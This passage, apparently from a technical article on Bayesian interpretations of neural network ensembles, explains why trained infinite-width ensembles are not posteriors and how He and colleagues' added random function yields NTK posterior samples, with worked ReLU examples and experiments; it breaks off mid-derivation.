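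The ReLU example fails the test, as a hand calculation shows (the figures are not a published result). Before training, the output at $x_1$ follows $\mathcal N(0,1)$, so draw the label $y$ from that distribution. Training on it gives predictions at a right angle that follow $\mathcal N(0.159\,y,\;0.924)$. Averaged over $y$, their variance is

$$0.924+0.159^2\times1=0.949.$$

The untrained network's variance at that input is 1. The covariance between the prediction and the label is 0.159, whereas the untrained network's outputs at the two inputs have covariance 0.318. The NNGP posterior matches the untrained network on both quantities, since its variance averages to $0.899+0.318^2=1$ and its prediction has covariance 0.318 with the label.

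| Angle from $x_1$ | Covariance with the label, untrained | Covariance with the label, trained and averaged | Variance, untrained | Variance, trained and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.609 | 0.471 | 1 | 0.870 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.159 | 1 | 0.949 |
| 120° | 0.109 | −0.029 | 1 | 1.008 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The averaged variance at a right angle falls further below 1 with depth. It is 0.879 with two hidden layers and 0.820 with three.

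At 120 degrees, training raises the variance whatever the label, so the conflict is visible even without averaging. In a Bayesian model with a non-Gaussian prior, a surprising observation can increase the variance, but the posterior variance averaged over all possible observations never exceeds the prior variance, so no prior could make every possible label increase it.

A failure of this kind exposes anyone who bets by the ensemble's predictions to a guaranteed loss. Suppose one contract pays the product $f(x_1)f(x_*)$, where $x_*$ is orthogonal to $x_1$, and another pays $f(x_1)^2$. Before the label arrives, their fair prices are 0.318 and 1. A bettor buys one unit of the product contract for 0.318 and sells 0.159 units of the other for 0.159. Once the label $y$ is known, the ensemble's mean at $x_*$ is $0.159\,y$, so the bettor is willing to sell the product contract for $0.159\,y^2$,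 which is exactly what they owe on the other contract. They lose 0.159 whatever the label is, even though every trade was fair by their own probabilities. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Someone who conditions on the label avoids this guaranteed loss, because they would price the product contract at $0.318\,y^2$.

The joint distribution also depends on the order of the predictions. If we predict the output at one of two inputs at a right angle from the untrained network, then train on the result to predict the output at the other, the first output has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.949. Reversing the order swaps these variances. The requirement that order not matter is the regression counterpart of the swapping condition that Fortini and Petrone give for sequences of observations.

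### The weaker martingale condition

*Martingale posterior distributions* replaces the requirement that the order of observations should not matter with a weaker condition, which raises the question of whether the trained ensemble could at least meet that one. The condition is that if we draw the next observation from the current prediction and update on it, the new prediction must on average equal the current one. A sequence with this property is a martingale.

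The martingale condition is much easier to satisfy than exchangeability. Consider a forecaster who, after every coin flip, moves the probability of heads a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Starting from 0.5, heads followed by tails gives 0.495, and tails followed by heads gives 0.505. The forecaster's probabilities meet the martingale condition, but no exchangeable model matches them because they depend on the order of the flips. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows for coin flips that the martingale condition is necessary for a Bayesian model but not sufficient.

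The condition is stated for repeated observations without inputs. In regression with fixed inputs, the natural version applies it to the prediction at each test input. The calculation above shows that the trained ensemble fails this version at the first label, where a variance of 1 becomes 0.949 on average. This failure alone does not rule out a martingale posterior, because the condition has to hold only from the observed data onwards.

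The trained ensemble also fails the weaker condition, for example with three inputs of length 1 at right angles to one another. Once the label at $x_1$ is known, the trained prediction has variance 0.924 at both $x_2$ and $x_*$. We then draw a label at $x_2$ from its prior and train a new ensemble on both labels. At $x_*$, the new ensemble has variance 0.875, and the dependence of its mean on the new label adds 0.017, for a total of 0.892 instead of 0.924.

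The ensemble's mean satisfies a martingale condition. On average, the new label equals the ensemble's current mean at $x_2$. If it equalled that mean exactly, the mean function would already pass through the new point, and adding the point would not change it. Since the new mean depends linearly on the new label, the average change is zero everywhere. For coin flips, the mean fully determines the prediction for the next flip. A Gaussian prediction also has a variance, and because of its variance the ensemble's full predictive distribution fails the martingale condition.

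### A Bayesian mean with a different spread

The ensemble's mean behaves so well because it is also the mean of the NTK posterior, the GP with prior kernel $\Theta$ conditioned on the same data. Averaging a very large number of trained networks therefore gives the same point predictions as Bayesian inference with that prior.

The ensemble's variance does not come from the same prior. It is never below the NNGP posterior's, and He and colleagues prove that it is never above the NTK posterior's. In the ReLU example at a right angle, the variance is 0.899 for the NNGP posterior, 0.924 for the ensemble and 1.949 for the NTK posterior. Rescaling the NTK prior to $c\,\Theta$ would leave the mean unchanged and multiply the variance by $c$, but given the values of $c$ found earlier, no single $c$ matches the ensemble's variance at every input.

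A correct mean can leave much of the distribution undetermined. Polson and Zantedeschi give the example of components that share an unknown failure probability with posterior mean 0.1. If the probability is certain to be 0.1, four components all fail one time in 10,000. If it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the mean is the same, but all four fail more than six times as often.

### One prior for all datasets

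The claim that the ensemble is not a posterior depends on requiring one prior for every dataset, since a prior chosen afterwards can match the ensemble on any single one. In fact, one prior can serve for far more than a single dataset, as long as the training inputs stay the same. Let $z$ be a random list of numbers, one for each training input, independent of the untrained network $f_0$. With $A(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ as before, define the random function

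$$f(x)=A(x)\,z+\big[f_0(x)-A(x)f_0(X)\big].$$

At the training inputs, the bracket is zero and $f(X)=z$, so observing the targets $y$ replaces $z$ with $y$. This gives the trained ensemble's distribution for every $y$. So with the training inputs fixed, no choice of targets could show that the ensemble is not a posterior.

This prior, however, depends on where the function will be measured. In the ReLU example with $z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$, its variances are the averaged variances from the table: 1 at $x_1$, 0.870 at 60 degrees from $x_1$ and 0.949 at 90 degrees. The input $x_1$ has a special role in this prior only because the measurement will be made there. If the experimenter measures at $x_2$ instead, the required prior changes. Prior beliefs about the function should not depend on where someone plans to measure it, which is why the strict definition of a Bayesian rule requires one prior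 for all choices of input.

The contradiction also disappears if the inputs have a fixed order and one only predicts the next target. Together, these predictions define a joint distribution, and each is a conditional probability under it. The contradiction returns if one predicts targets further ahead or in a different order.

### Useful predictions without a posterior

The ensemble's error bars can still be correct. Suppose the true function $f$ is drawn from the untrained network's distribution and the training targets are its exact values. The ensemble's mean then misses the true value at $x$ by $f(x)-A(x)f(X)$. This error has the same form as the bracket that makes trained networks differ from one another, so it has the same variance. The ensemble's variance therefore equals the mean squared error of its mean, and a 95% band contains the true value 95% of the time.

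That guarantee is an average over all possible targets, and the bands can be slightly off centre for particular ones. If the label at $x_1$ is 2, the true value at an input at a right angle to $x_1$ follows $\mathcal N(0.637,\,0.899)$, while the ensemble predicts $\mathcal N(0.318,\,0.924)$. The ensemble's 95% band then contains the true value 94% of the time, so coverage in this example is only slightly lower even though the ensemble's distribution is not a posterior. The ensemble's predictions are too low when the label is large and positive, and too high when it is large and negative. The NNGP posterior avoids this bias and has a narrower band.

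*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats that the trained ensemble has no posterior interpretation, but relates the ensemble's variance to the error in random network distillation. This method trains one network to copy the outputs of another that stays at its random starting weights, and uses the squared copying error to measure how unfamiliar an input is. At infinite width, half the expected squared error equals the ensemble's variance, so the variance can be interpreted as a prediction error even though it is not a posterior variance. The half arises because the copying network's own random start contributes as much error as the random function it copies.

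Statisticians already use methods that guarantee coverage but are not posteriors, such as conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on past data to build a set of plausible values for the next observation. If the data are exchangeable, the set contains the observation with at least the chosen probability, however poor the model. Datta and colleagues prove that, in the case without inputs, no countably additive exchangeable distribution over infinite sequences has the standard conformal predictions as its conditional probabilities. They conclude that such a method is suitable as a final check on a prediction, but not as a state of belief to update and reuse.

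Someone who needs one set of error bars at the end of a project may lose little by using the trained ensemble's. The inconsistency matters to someone choosing which measurement to make next, who needs to know how each possible measurement would change their uncertainty. Under the ensemble's formula, measuring at 120 degrees from the point of interest would increase the uncertainty there whatever the result, while under the NNGP's formula it would reduce it slightly.

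Functions in real problems are not draws from an untrained network, so accuracy on them has to be measured in experiments. In *Neural Networks Asymptotic Behaviours for the Resolution of Inverse Problems*, Del Debbio, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2024) used a toy physics problem with a known answer, recovering the energy spectrum of a quantum harmonic oscillator from simulated measurements at 100 points in time. Both infinite-width Gaussian processes, the NNGP and the trained-ensemble distribution, did better than finite networks, whose accuracy approached theirs as the layers grew wider. Del Debbio et al. point out that the trained-ensemble distribution nevertheless has no interpretation as a probabilistic model.

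He et al. compared ordinary ensembles with ones that include the missing variance, using flight delays from 2008. They trained on the first 700,000 flights of the year and tested on later ones. The ordinary ensembles did slightly better on flights soon after the training period, when conditions had changed little, and worse as the data drifted further from the training data. He et al. expect the wider error bars of their Bayesian version to help where ordinary ensembles are likely to be overconfident, as when the test data differ from the training data. They do not claim that wider error bars are better in general, because in practice every model is misspecified.

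## Changing the random start so that training samples a posterior

The Bayesian ensembles of He and colleagues are based on a method called sample-then-optimise, which draws a random function from the prior and then fits it to the data by ordinary training. The fitted function is an exact draw from the posterior under certain conditions, the simplest case being a model that is linear in its weights, with a Gaussian prior and noise-free observations.

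### Why it works for a linear model

Suppose the model is $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where the weights have independent standard Gaussian priors, and the only observation is $y=2$ at the input $(1,1)$. This observation requires $w_1+w_2=2$ and gives no other information about the weights.

Suppose gradient descent starts from a random draw such as $(1.5,-0.5)$, whose sum is 1. The gradient of the error points along $(1,1)$, so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and training ends at $(2,0)$. The sum has risen to 2, but the difference $w_1-w_2$ is still 2.

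Under the prior, the sum and the difference are independent, so conditioning on the sum does not change the distribution of the difference. The posterior therefore has a sum of exactly 2 and a difference that follows $\mathcal N(0,2)$. Gradient descent from random starts gives the same distribution, because it moves the sum to 2 without changing the difference.

The argument is the same for any number of weights. Let $f(x)=\phi(x)\cdot w$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of fixed features, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the training inputs. Every gradient step is a combination of these rows. The part of the starting weights $w_0$ perpendicular to all the rows never changes, and the remaining part converges to the only value that fits the data:

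$$w_\infty=w_0+\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}(y-\Phi w_0).$$

Perpendicular parts of a standard Gaussian vector are independent, so conditioning also leaves the perpendicular part with its prior distribution.

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that sample-then-optimise is equivalent to pathwise conditioning, which writes a posterior draw as a prior draw plus a correction of this kind. Computing the correction directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, so for large datasets, reaching the same weights by optimisation can require less computation.

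Matthews, Hron and colleagues described the method under this name in a 2017 workshop paper, but the idea is older. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) attributes a version that includes observation noise to Papandreou and Yuille (2010), and He and colleagues trace related ideas to a 1991 astrophysics paper by Hoffman and Ribak. *Subspace Splitting Fast Sampling from Gaussian Posterior Distributions of Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) calls the link between optimisation and Gaussian sampling well known.

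The method fails if the learning rates do not match the prior. Suppose $w_1$ has prior variance 4 and $w_2$ has prior variance 1. If the sum turns out higher than expected, conditioning attributes four fifths of the difference to $w_1$, because $w_1$ was more uncertain. Gradient descent with equal learning rates splits the difference equally. Giving $w_1$ four times the learning rate of $w_2$ corrects this. In terms of kernels, the covariance of the random starting function must be proportional to the tangent kernel that governs training. For a network trained in all layers, these are $K$ and $\Theta$ respectively, which are generally not proportional.

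### Training only the last layer

One way to make the kernels match is to draw all the weights at random and then train only the last layer until the network fits the data. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, which start as independent Gaussians, so this is sample-then-optimise for a linear model whose features are the responses of the last hidden layer. The starting function and the training have the same kernel. At infinite width that kernel is $K$, so the trained network is a draw from the NNGP posterior, as Lee and colleagues noted in 2019.

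The random network in the ReLU example started with output $-1$ at $x_1$ and $0.5$ at $x_*$, an input at a right angle to $x_1$. Training only the output weights raises the output at $x_1$ by 2, to the target of 1, and the output at $x_*$ by $0.318\times2=0.637$, to 1.137. Training all the weights raised the output at $x_*$ only to 0.818. Over many random starts, training only the output weights gives outputs at $x_*$ with mean 0.318 and variance 0.899, the same as in the NNGP posterior.

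Training has to continue until the network fits the data. The output distributions partway through last-layer training are not posteriors for noisier data, although Juengermann and colleagues describe the output during this training as an interpolation between prior and posterior. In the ReLU example, when the mean has moved halfway to its final value, the variance has made three quarters of its change. Conditioning on a noisy measurement instead of an exact one would reduce both changes by the same fraction.

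The disadvantage of training only the last layer, as He and colleagues point out, is that the earlier layers supply only random features. This is also true of exact Bayesian inference in the infinite-width limit. In a narrower network, however, the exact posterior favours settings of the earlier layers that explain the data well, whereas last-layer training gives each random setting equal weight.

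Neural linear models, which Juengermann and colleagues also review, train the earlier layers first and then fit the last layer by Bayesian linear regression. The features are learned from the data, but only the last layer's weights have a prior, so the error bars leave out uncertainty about the features.

### Training all the layers

He et al. take the opposite approach. They train all the layers as usual, with kernel $\Theta$, and change the random start so that its kernel is also $\Theta$. To do this, they add a random component with kernel $\Theta-K$, which supplies the missing variance. This component must not alter the gradients, or the training kernel would change too.

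As before, write $v$ for the last layer's weights and $u$ for all the others. The procedure for each member of the ensemble is as follows:

1. Draw starting weights $w_0=(u_0,v_0)$ in the usual way.
2. Draw a second, independent set of weights from the same distribution and keep only its earlier layers, $\tilde u$.
3. Define the function $\delta(x)=\nabla_uf(x,w_0)\cdot\tilde u$, which stays the same throughout training.
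4. Train all the weights of $f$ so that the sum $f(x,w)+\delta(x)$ fits the data.
5. Use the same sum for predictions.

The function $\delta$ is the rate at which the output at $x$ would change if the earlier layers' weights moved from $u_0$ in the direction $\tilde u$. For given starting weights, $\delta$ is linear in the Gaussian vector $\tilde u$, so in the NTK parameterisation it is exactly a GP at any width, with kernel $\nabla_uf(x,w_0)\cdot\nabla_uf(x',w_0)$. This kernel is the earlier layers' contribution to the tangent kernel, and it converges to $\Theta-K$ as the width grows.

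The two random components must also be independent. Both depend on $w_0$ at finite width, but in the infinite-width limit the kernel of $\delta$ is the same for every $w_0$, so knowing the untrained network $f_0$ gives no information about $\delta$. He and colleagues prove that $f_0+\delta$ converges to a GP with kernel $\Theta$.

Since $\delta$ does not depend on the trainable weights, adding it leaves their gradients as they were. Training therefore gives

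$$f_\infty(x)+\delta(x)=f_0(x)+\delta(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(f_0(X)+\delta(X)-y\big).$$

The random start and the correction from training both have kernel $\Theta$, so the result is a draw from the NTK posterior. Training an ordinary network on the targets $y-\delta(X)$ and adding $\delta(x)$ to its predictions gives the same result.

In the ReLU example,

$$\delta(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac2m}\sum_{j:\,u_j\cdot x>0}v_j\,\tilde u_j\cdot x.$$

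It has variance 1 at every input of length 1, and its values at $x_1$ and $x_*$ are uncorrelated. Suppose that for the network above, $\delta$ is $0.4$ at $x_1$ and $-0.7$ at $x_*$. The combined function then starts at $-0.6$ at $x_1$ and $-0.2$ at $x_*$. Training raises it by $1.6$ at $x_1$ and by $0.159\times1.6=0.255$ at $x_*$, so the prediction at $x_*$ is $-0.2+0.255=0.055$.

Over many draws, the prediction at $x_*$ has mean 0.159 and variance $2-0.318^2/2=1.949$. The new ensemble also passes the label-averaging test that the ordinary ensemble failed. Before training, the combined function has variance 2 at every input. If the label at $x_1$ is drawn from the function's distribution before training, the variance at $x_*$ after training, taken over both draws and labels, is still $1.949+0.159^2\times2=2$.

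The extra computation is modest. Software can find $\delta(x)$ without writing out the whole gradient, using about as much computation as three ordinary evaluations of the network. The user can compute $\delta(x)$ once for the training inputs and store it. Predictions at new inputs need it too, so the user must keep three sets of weights for each member instead of one.

### The weights behind this posterior

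The NTK posterior is a Bayesian posterior for a different model from the original network. The last layer is linear, so the untrained network can be written as $f_0(x)=\nabla_vf(x,w_0)\cdot v_0$. Adding $\delta$ gives

$$f_0(x)+\delta(x)=\nabla_wf(x,w_0)\cdot\theta_0,\qquad \theta_0=(\tilde u,v_0).$$

This is a linear model with the network's starting gradients as features and independent standard Gaussian coefficients $\theta_0$. At infinite width, training changes the network's function in the same way that it changes this linear model's. The procedure of He and colleagues is therefore another case of sample-then-optimise, and it samples the posterior over the coefficients $\theta$.

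These coefficients differ from the network's weights. After training, the earlier layers' part of $\theta$ equals $\tilde u$ plus the change in those layers' weights, while the weights themselves equal $u_0$ plus the same change. If the original network has a Gaussian prior on its own weights, its posterior converges to the NNGP posterior as width goes to infinity. The NTK posterior is the exact posterior predictive of the linearised model in that limit, but not of the network itself. Zanger and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the exact posterior predictive of an infinitely wide neural network.

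He and colleagues also propose training the linear model directly. Each member is then an exact posterior draw at any width, with its own starting tangent kernel as the prior kernel. The features in this model are still random and fixed. Training all the layers at infinite width also learns no new features, although it uses the gradients of every layer as features instead of only the last layer's responses. A finite network can learn features, but its tangent kernel then changes during training, so the result is no longer an exact posterior draw.

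### Why the error bars are wider

The NTK posterior has the largest variance, followed by the trained ensemble and then the NNGP posterior. To see why the NTK posterior's variance is larger than the ensemble's, split the modified network's prediction into the ordinary trained network's prediction and the part contributed by $\delta$:

$$\delta(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\delta(X).$$

The two parts are independent, so their variances add, and the total is at least the ordinary network's variance. At the right-angle input, $\delta$ adds 1.025 to the ensemble's variance of 0.924, for a total of 1.949.

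| Angle from $x_1$ | NNGP posterior variance | Trained-ensemble variance | NTK posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.629 | 0.648 | 1.556 |
| 90° | 0.899 | 0.924 | 1.949 |
| 120° | 0.988 | 1.007 | 1.998 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At 120 degrees, where training made the ordinary ensemble more uncertain than before, the NTK posterior's variance falls slightly, from 2 to 1.998.

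Much of the extra width arises because the modified networks start with twice the variance. Doubling the ordinary ensemble's variance would give 1.848 at 90 degrees, close to the NTK posterior's 1.949, and 2.014 at 120 degrees, slightly above the posterior's. With three hidden ReLU layers, the modified networks would start with a variance of 4 instead of 2. Whether the ordinary ensemble's error bars are too narrow for a real problem depends on which prior better describes the function being learned, not on this ordering.

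### Experiments with finite ensembles

He et al. first checked whether finite networks reproduce the NTK posterior. The target was $x\sin x$ with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the 20 training points lay in two clusters with a gap between them. Each ensemble had 20 networks, each with two hidden layers of 512 units and an activation function for which both kernels have exact formulas.

The modified ensemble's mean and 95% band matched the NTK posterior. To allow for the noise, its members trained on noisy targets with a penalty for moving their weights from their starting values. An ensemble with both changes but no $\delta$ had a similar mean and a narrower band, so the extra width came from $\delta$. Away from the training points, the NNGP posterior and the other ensembles were overconfident.

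The added randomness makes the mean harder to estimate. He et al. found that in small ensembles, the modified version's mean was less accurate than the mean of the version without $\delta$, though its spread was still about right. In the ReLU example at a right angle, the modified ensemble would need about 2.1 times as many networks as the ordinary one to estimate the mean equally precisely. He et al. suggest using separate networks for the mean and the uncertainty.

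The flight-delay experiment used ensembles of only five networks, with four hidden layers of 100 units. Each network also estimated how noisy each flight's delay was. He and colleagues tested the ensembles on five blocks of 100,000 flights, each from later in the year than the last. They then pooled the blocks and measured the error on predictions above a given level of confidence. The modified ensembles had lower error at every level, and their advantage grew as the required confidence rose. However, these ensembles did slightly worse on the block just after the training period, so the advantage depends on including data that had drifted.

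For classification, He and colleagues treated the labels as numbers and rescaled the outputs on held-out data to obtain class probabilities. The resulting confidences are not exact posterior probabilities, even at infinite width. They trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST digits and tested them on MNIST and NotMNIST, a set of letter images. A digit classifier cannot label a letter correctly, so they counted every answer on NotMNIST as wrong. A good method should have low confidence on the letters.

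On the digits alone, the modified ensembles made about 0.2% more errors than the others. On the combined test set, their error among predictions with confidence above 0.6 was over 15% lower than that of any other ensemble. Cautious predictions had a strong advantage in this test, because every NotMNIST image counted as an error whatever the answer. The other ensembles included some with the noise and penalty but without $\delta$, so the improvement again came from $\delta$. The larger modified ensembles also closely matched the exact NTK posterior.

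The advantage did not carry over to a harder task, in which convolutional networks with 100 channels were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and the unfamiliar inputs were images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The modified ensembles were among the most accurate on CIFAR-10, but they did not clearly differ from the other ensembles in how confidence related to errors on the combined test set.

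That result also depended on how He and colleagues scaled the numerical labels. In the main comparison, they tuned the scale separately for each method. When they instead used one untuned scale for all the methods, chosen to suit the modified networks, the modified ensembles were slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 but better at giving unfamiliar images low confidence. Larger labels tend to produce more confident predictions, so the scale of the prior relative to the labels can determine which method looks better.

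### Where the benefit comes from

The conference's reviewers disagreed about the method's value. One could not see where the benefit of an ensemble's posterior interpretation came from, and did not change their mind after He and colleagues responded. Another strongly supported the paper because it explained precisely why ordinary ensembles are not posterior samples and how to change them so that they are. But this reviewer was puzzled that a valid approximation to a posterior did worse than ordinary ensembles on the flight data before any drift.

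That result is less surprising if the prior fits the flight data poorly. A posterior is optimal on average over functions drawn from its prior, and nobody chose the kernel $\Theta$ to describe flight delays. He et al. acknowledge that their ensembles may do worse when confident predictions are not harmful, and suggest adjusting the kernel's settings.

The experiments do not fully answer the sceptical reviewer, because adding $\delta$ both turns the ensemble into a posterior and widens its error bars. A comparison with an ordinary ensemble whose error bars are widened by a constant factor would help separate the two effects. In the ReLU example, doubling the ordinary ensemble's variance brings it close to the NTK posterior variance at most angles far from the data, so wider error bars could explain much of the improvement on unfamiliar inputs.

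He et al. did not test the method on choosing the next measurement, where the ordinary ensemble's inconsistency matters most. They list active learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, as future work.

Another reviewer asked why one would train many networks rather than compute the NTK posterior directly, at least for small and medium-sized datasets. When the exact calculation is feasible, it avoids the errors from finite width and a limited number of ensemble members. Ensembles are more useful for datasets the size of the flight data, or for architectures whose kernel takes too much computation. A third reviewer doubted that the theory applied to such networks, because their tangent kernels change during training, and wanted more comparisons with the exact posterior on larger problems. The published paper includes a comparison for MNIST, but He and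 colleagues did not have the computing resources to make one for the convolutional networks.

### Posterior samples from copying errors

Zanger and colleagues use the same function $\delta$ to obtain posterior samples without training an ensemble. They start from random network distillation, in which one network is trained to copy a frozen random network. This needs no labels, because the variance of the trained ensemble does not depend on them. In the ReLU example at a right angle, the expected squared copying error is 1.848, twice the ensemble variance.

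In practice, the copying network usually has many outputs, each learning to copy a different output of the frozen network. At infinite width, these outputs are independent even though they share hidden layers. Zanger and colleagues prove that half the mean squared error over $k$ outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of $k+1$ networks. One pair of networks can therefore estimate the variance in place of an ensemble, but its estimate is just as noisy. With ten outputs, the standard deviation of the estimate is 45% of the true variance, and with 512 outputs it is about 6%.

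To obtain a posterior, they replace the frozen network with $\delta$, a function built from the copying network's own starting gradients. The copying error is the difference between the copying network and its target, $\delta$. At the start, the network contributes covariance $K$ to this error and $\delta$ contributes $\Theta-K$, so the error has kernel $\Theta$. Training then removes the error at the training inputs and changes it elsewhere according to the same kernel. The remaining error is a draw from the NTK posterior minus the posterior's mean. Its variance at the right-angle input is 1.949, which doesn't need correcting by a factor of two.

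Adding this error to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a posterior draw, and a copying network with $k$ outputs gives $k$ independent draws. The mean has to come from another model, but at infinite width one additional network is enough if we subtract its untrained output throughout training, so that the fitted function starts at exactly zero.

Zanger and colleagues tested both versions on 10 training points and 5,000 test points in three dimensions. They compared the variance of 512 separately trained networks with the errors of one copying network with 512 outputs. For the modified version, the separate networks included He and colleagues' $\delta$. The average squared gap between the two estimates fell sharply for both versions as the networks grew wider. At large widths, the estimates were strongly correlated and similar in size. Some of the remaining gap is sampling error, because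 each estimate has a standard deviation of about 6% of the true variance even at infinite width.

The experiment confirms the predicted trend on a small artificial problem but does not test whether the samples are useful. The theory also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas random network distillation is best known from reinforcement learning, where the program's own choices keep changing the data. When networks of ordinary width learn features, their outputs may not stay independent, and Zanger and colleagues leave open how much of the equivalence still holds.

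## Observation noise, noisy training and classification

The formulas for the trained ensemble assume exact labels, noiseless gradient descent and squared-error loss. Real training rarely meets all three assumptions. Relaxing them changes the distribution of the trained networks, and with the right kind of noise added, gradient descent samples from an exact posterior.

### Penalising distance from the starting weights

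If the labels contain measurement errors, a network trained until it fits them exactly fits the errors too. One remedy is to penalise the weights for moving away from their starting values $w_0$:

$$L_\beta(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i\big(f(x_i,w)-y_i\big)^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2.$$

For the linearised network, we can find where this training ends. The gradient of the loss is zero there, so

$$\beta\,(w_\infty-w_0)=\sum_i\big(y_i-f_\infty(x_i)\big)\,\nabla_wf(x_i,w_0).$$

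The total change in the weights is thus a combination of the gradients at the training inputs, in proportion to the errors that remain. Substituting this into the linearised network and solving for those errors gives

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\big(\Theta(X,X)+\beta I\big)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

This solution differs from the one without a penalty only by the term $\beta I$, which enters as observation noise of variance $\beta$ does in GP regression. Averaged over random starts, the prediction is the mean of the NTK posterior with that noise. In the ReLU example with $\beta=0.1$, the network whose initial outputs were $-1$ at $x_1$ and $0.5$ at a right angle to $x_1$ ends with outputs of 0.905 and 0.803, compared with 1 and 0.818 without the penalty.

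He and colleagues, among others, had already used this penalty, but they assumed that a wide network trained with it still behaves like its linearisation. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues proved this in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2026). Earlier proofs relied on the training error shrinking exponentially to zero. The penalty prevents this, so Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead showed that the gradient of the penalised loss shrinks exponentially. It does so because the penalty adds $\beta$ to the curvature of the loss in every direction, which in a wide network outweighs any negative curvature from the network itself.

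The network therefore stays within order $1/\sqrt m$ of its linearisation throughout training, up to logarithmic factors. This proof excludes ReLU, as does Lee and colleagues' proof for training without a penalty, but it doesn't require $\Theta(X,X)$ to be invertible when the penalty is positive.

The value of $\beta$ equals the noise variance only if the loss sums the squared errors with a factor of one half, as above. Many programs instead average the squared errors over the $n$ training points. If the penalty is $\beta'\|w-w_0\|^2$, the implied noise variance is then $n\beta'$, so keeping $\beta'$ fixed while collecting more data means assuming noisier labels.

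### Choosing the prior mean

A single penalised network gives the NTK posterior mean for a prior whose mean is the network's own random starting function. Nobody would choose such a prior. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues replace the starting function with any function $m(x)$ by training the shifted network

$$\tilde f(x,w)=f(x,w)-f(x,w_0)+m(x).$$

The two added terms do not depend on $w$, so the gradients are the same as before, but the function now starts at exactly $m$. At infinite width it ends at

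$$m(x)+\Theta(x,X)\big(\Theta(X,X)+\beta I\big)^{-1}\big(y-m(X)\big),$$

whatever the random start. One training run therefore gives the posterior mean for the chosen prior, at the cost of storing the starting weights and evaluating the network twice.

Setting the last layer's weights to zero would also make the untrained output zero, but it would change the training kernel from $\Theta$ to $K$. The gradients of the earlier layers are proportional to the last layer's weights, so they would vanish.

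The main experiments tested whether finite networks approach the predicted solution. On a synthetic problem and three standard regression datasets, both the trained weights and the held-out predictions came closer to the linearised solution as the width grew. Another experiment used the prior mean $m$ to transfer knowledge between two artificial tasks whose target functions shared a slow sine wave but had different fast ones. Using a network trained on the first task as $m$ for the second gave a lower test error than a zero prior mean at every training set size, especially with 20 points or fewer. The tasks were similar by design, so the experiment shows that a good prior mean helps but not how often one is available. None of these experiments tested error bars.

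### Noise missing from the ensemble's spread

At infinite width, the shifted network makes the same predictions from every random initialisation. Predictions do vary across the ordinary penalised ensemble, but Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues note that their covariance combines $K$ and $\Theta$ and does not directly correspond to the posterior covariance of any GP.

The covariance would be wrong even if the kernels matched. The one-weight model from the first section has prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and, after the observation $y=1$, posterior $\mathcal N(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Drawing $w_0$ from the prior and minimising $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac12(w-w_0)^2$ gives $(1+w_0)/2$, which has the right mean but a variance of only $\tfrac14$. Every run uses the same noisy measurement as its target, so the spread across runs leaves out the uncertainty from measurement error. If each run instead draws its own target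 $\tilde y\sim\mathcal N(1,1)$, the result is $(\tilde y+w_0)/2$, which has the correct variance of $\tfrac12$.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that this recipe gives exact posterior samples for any linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. It also gives an equivalent version that keeps the function drawn from the prior fixed and trains a second function to correct it. When this version is applied to neural networks, each ensemble member is the sum of a frozen random network and a trainable one, and the sum is fitted to its own perturbed copy of the data.

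Osband and colleagues wanted these ensembles for exploration in reinforcement learning. A program that has never received a reward may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, and then its predictions don't favor trying anything new. The frozen networks keep the members' predictions different where there are no data. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are no longer exact for nonlinear models, and say they are ambivalent about whether the frozen networks' effect is philosophically Bayesian.

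For infinitely wide networks trained in all layers, the remaining error comes from a mismatch between kernels. The trainable and frozen networks each contribute an independent random function with kernel $K$, so their sum has kernel $2K$ at initialization, but training uses $\Theta$. The variances below are for the ReLU example with one observation and noise variance 0.1, and all the ensembles use the penalty with $\beta=0.1$.

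| Distribution | At $x_1$ | 90° from $x_1$ | 120° from $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with the penalty only | 0.002 | 0.926 | 1.007 |
| With noisy targets as well | 0.093 | 0.929 | 1.007 |
| With noisy targets and frozen random networks | 0.095 | 1.855 | 2.014 |
| NTK posterior | 0.095 | 1.952 | 1.998 |

The noisy targets correct almost all the error at the training input but have little effect elsewhere. The frozen networks bring the variance at 90 degrees close to the posterior's. At 120 degrees, however, the variance rises above its starting value of 2 for every label, which is impossible under any prior. Replacing each frozen network with the random function of He and colleagues, which has kernel $\Theta-K$, would give the last row exactly.

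### Posterior variance without sampling

Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, avoid sampling altogether and compute the NTK posterior covariance from a few posterior means. Let $M=\Theta(x,X)(\Theta(X,X)+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$, and let $U$ and $\Lambda$ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\Theta(X,X)$. The amount that the data subtract from the prior covariance is

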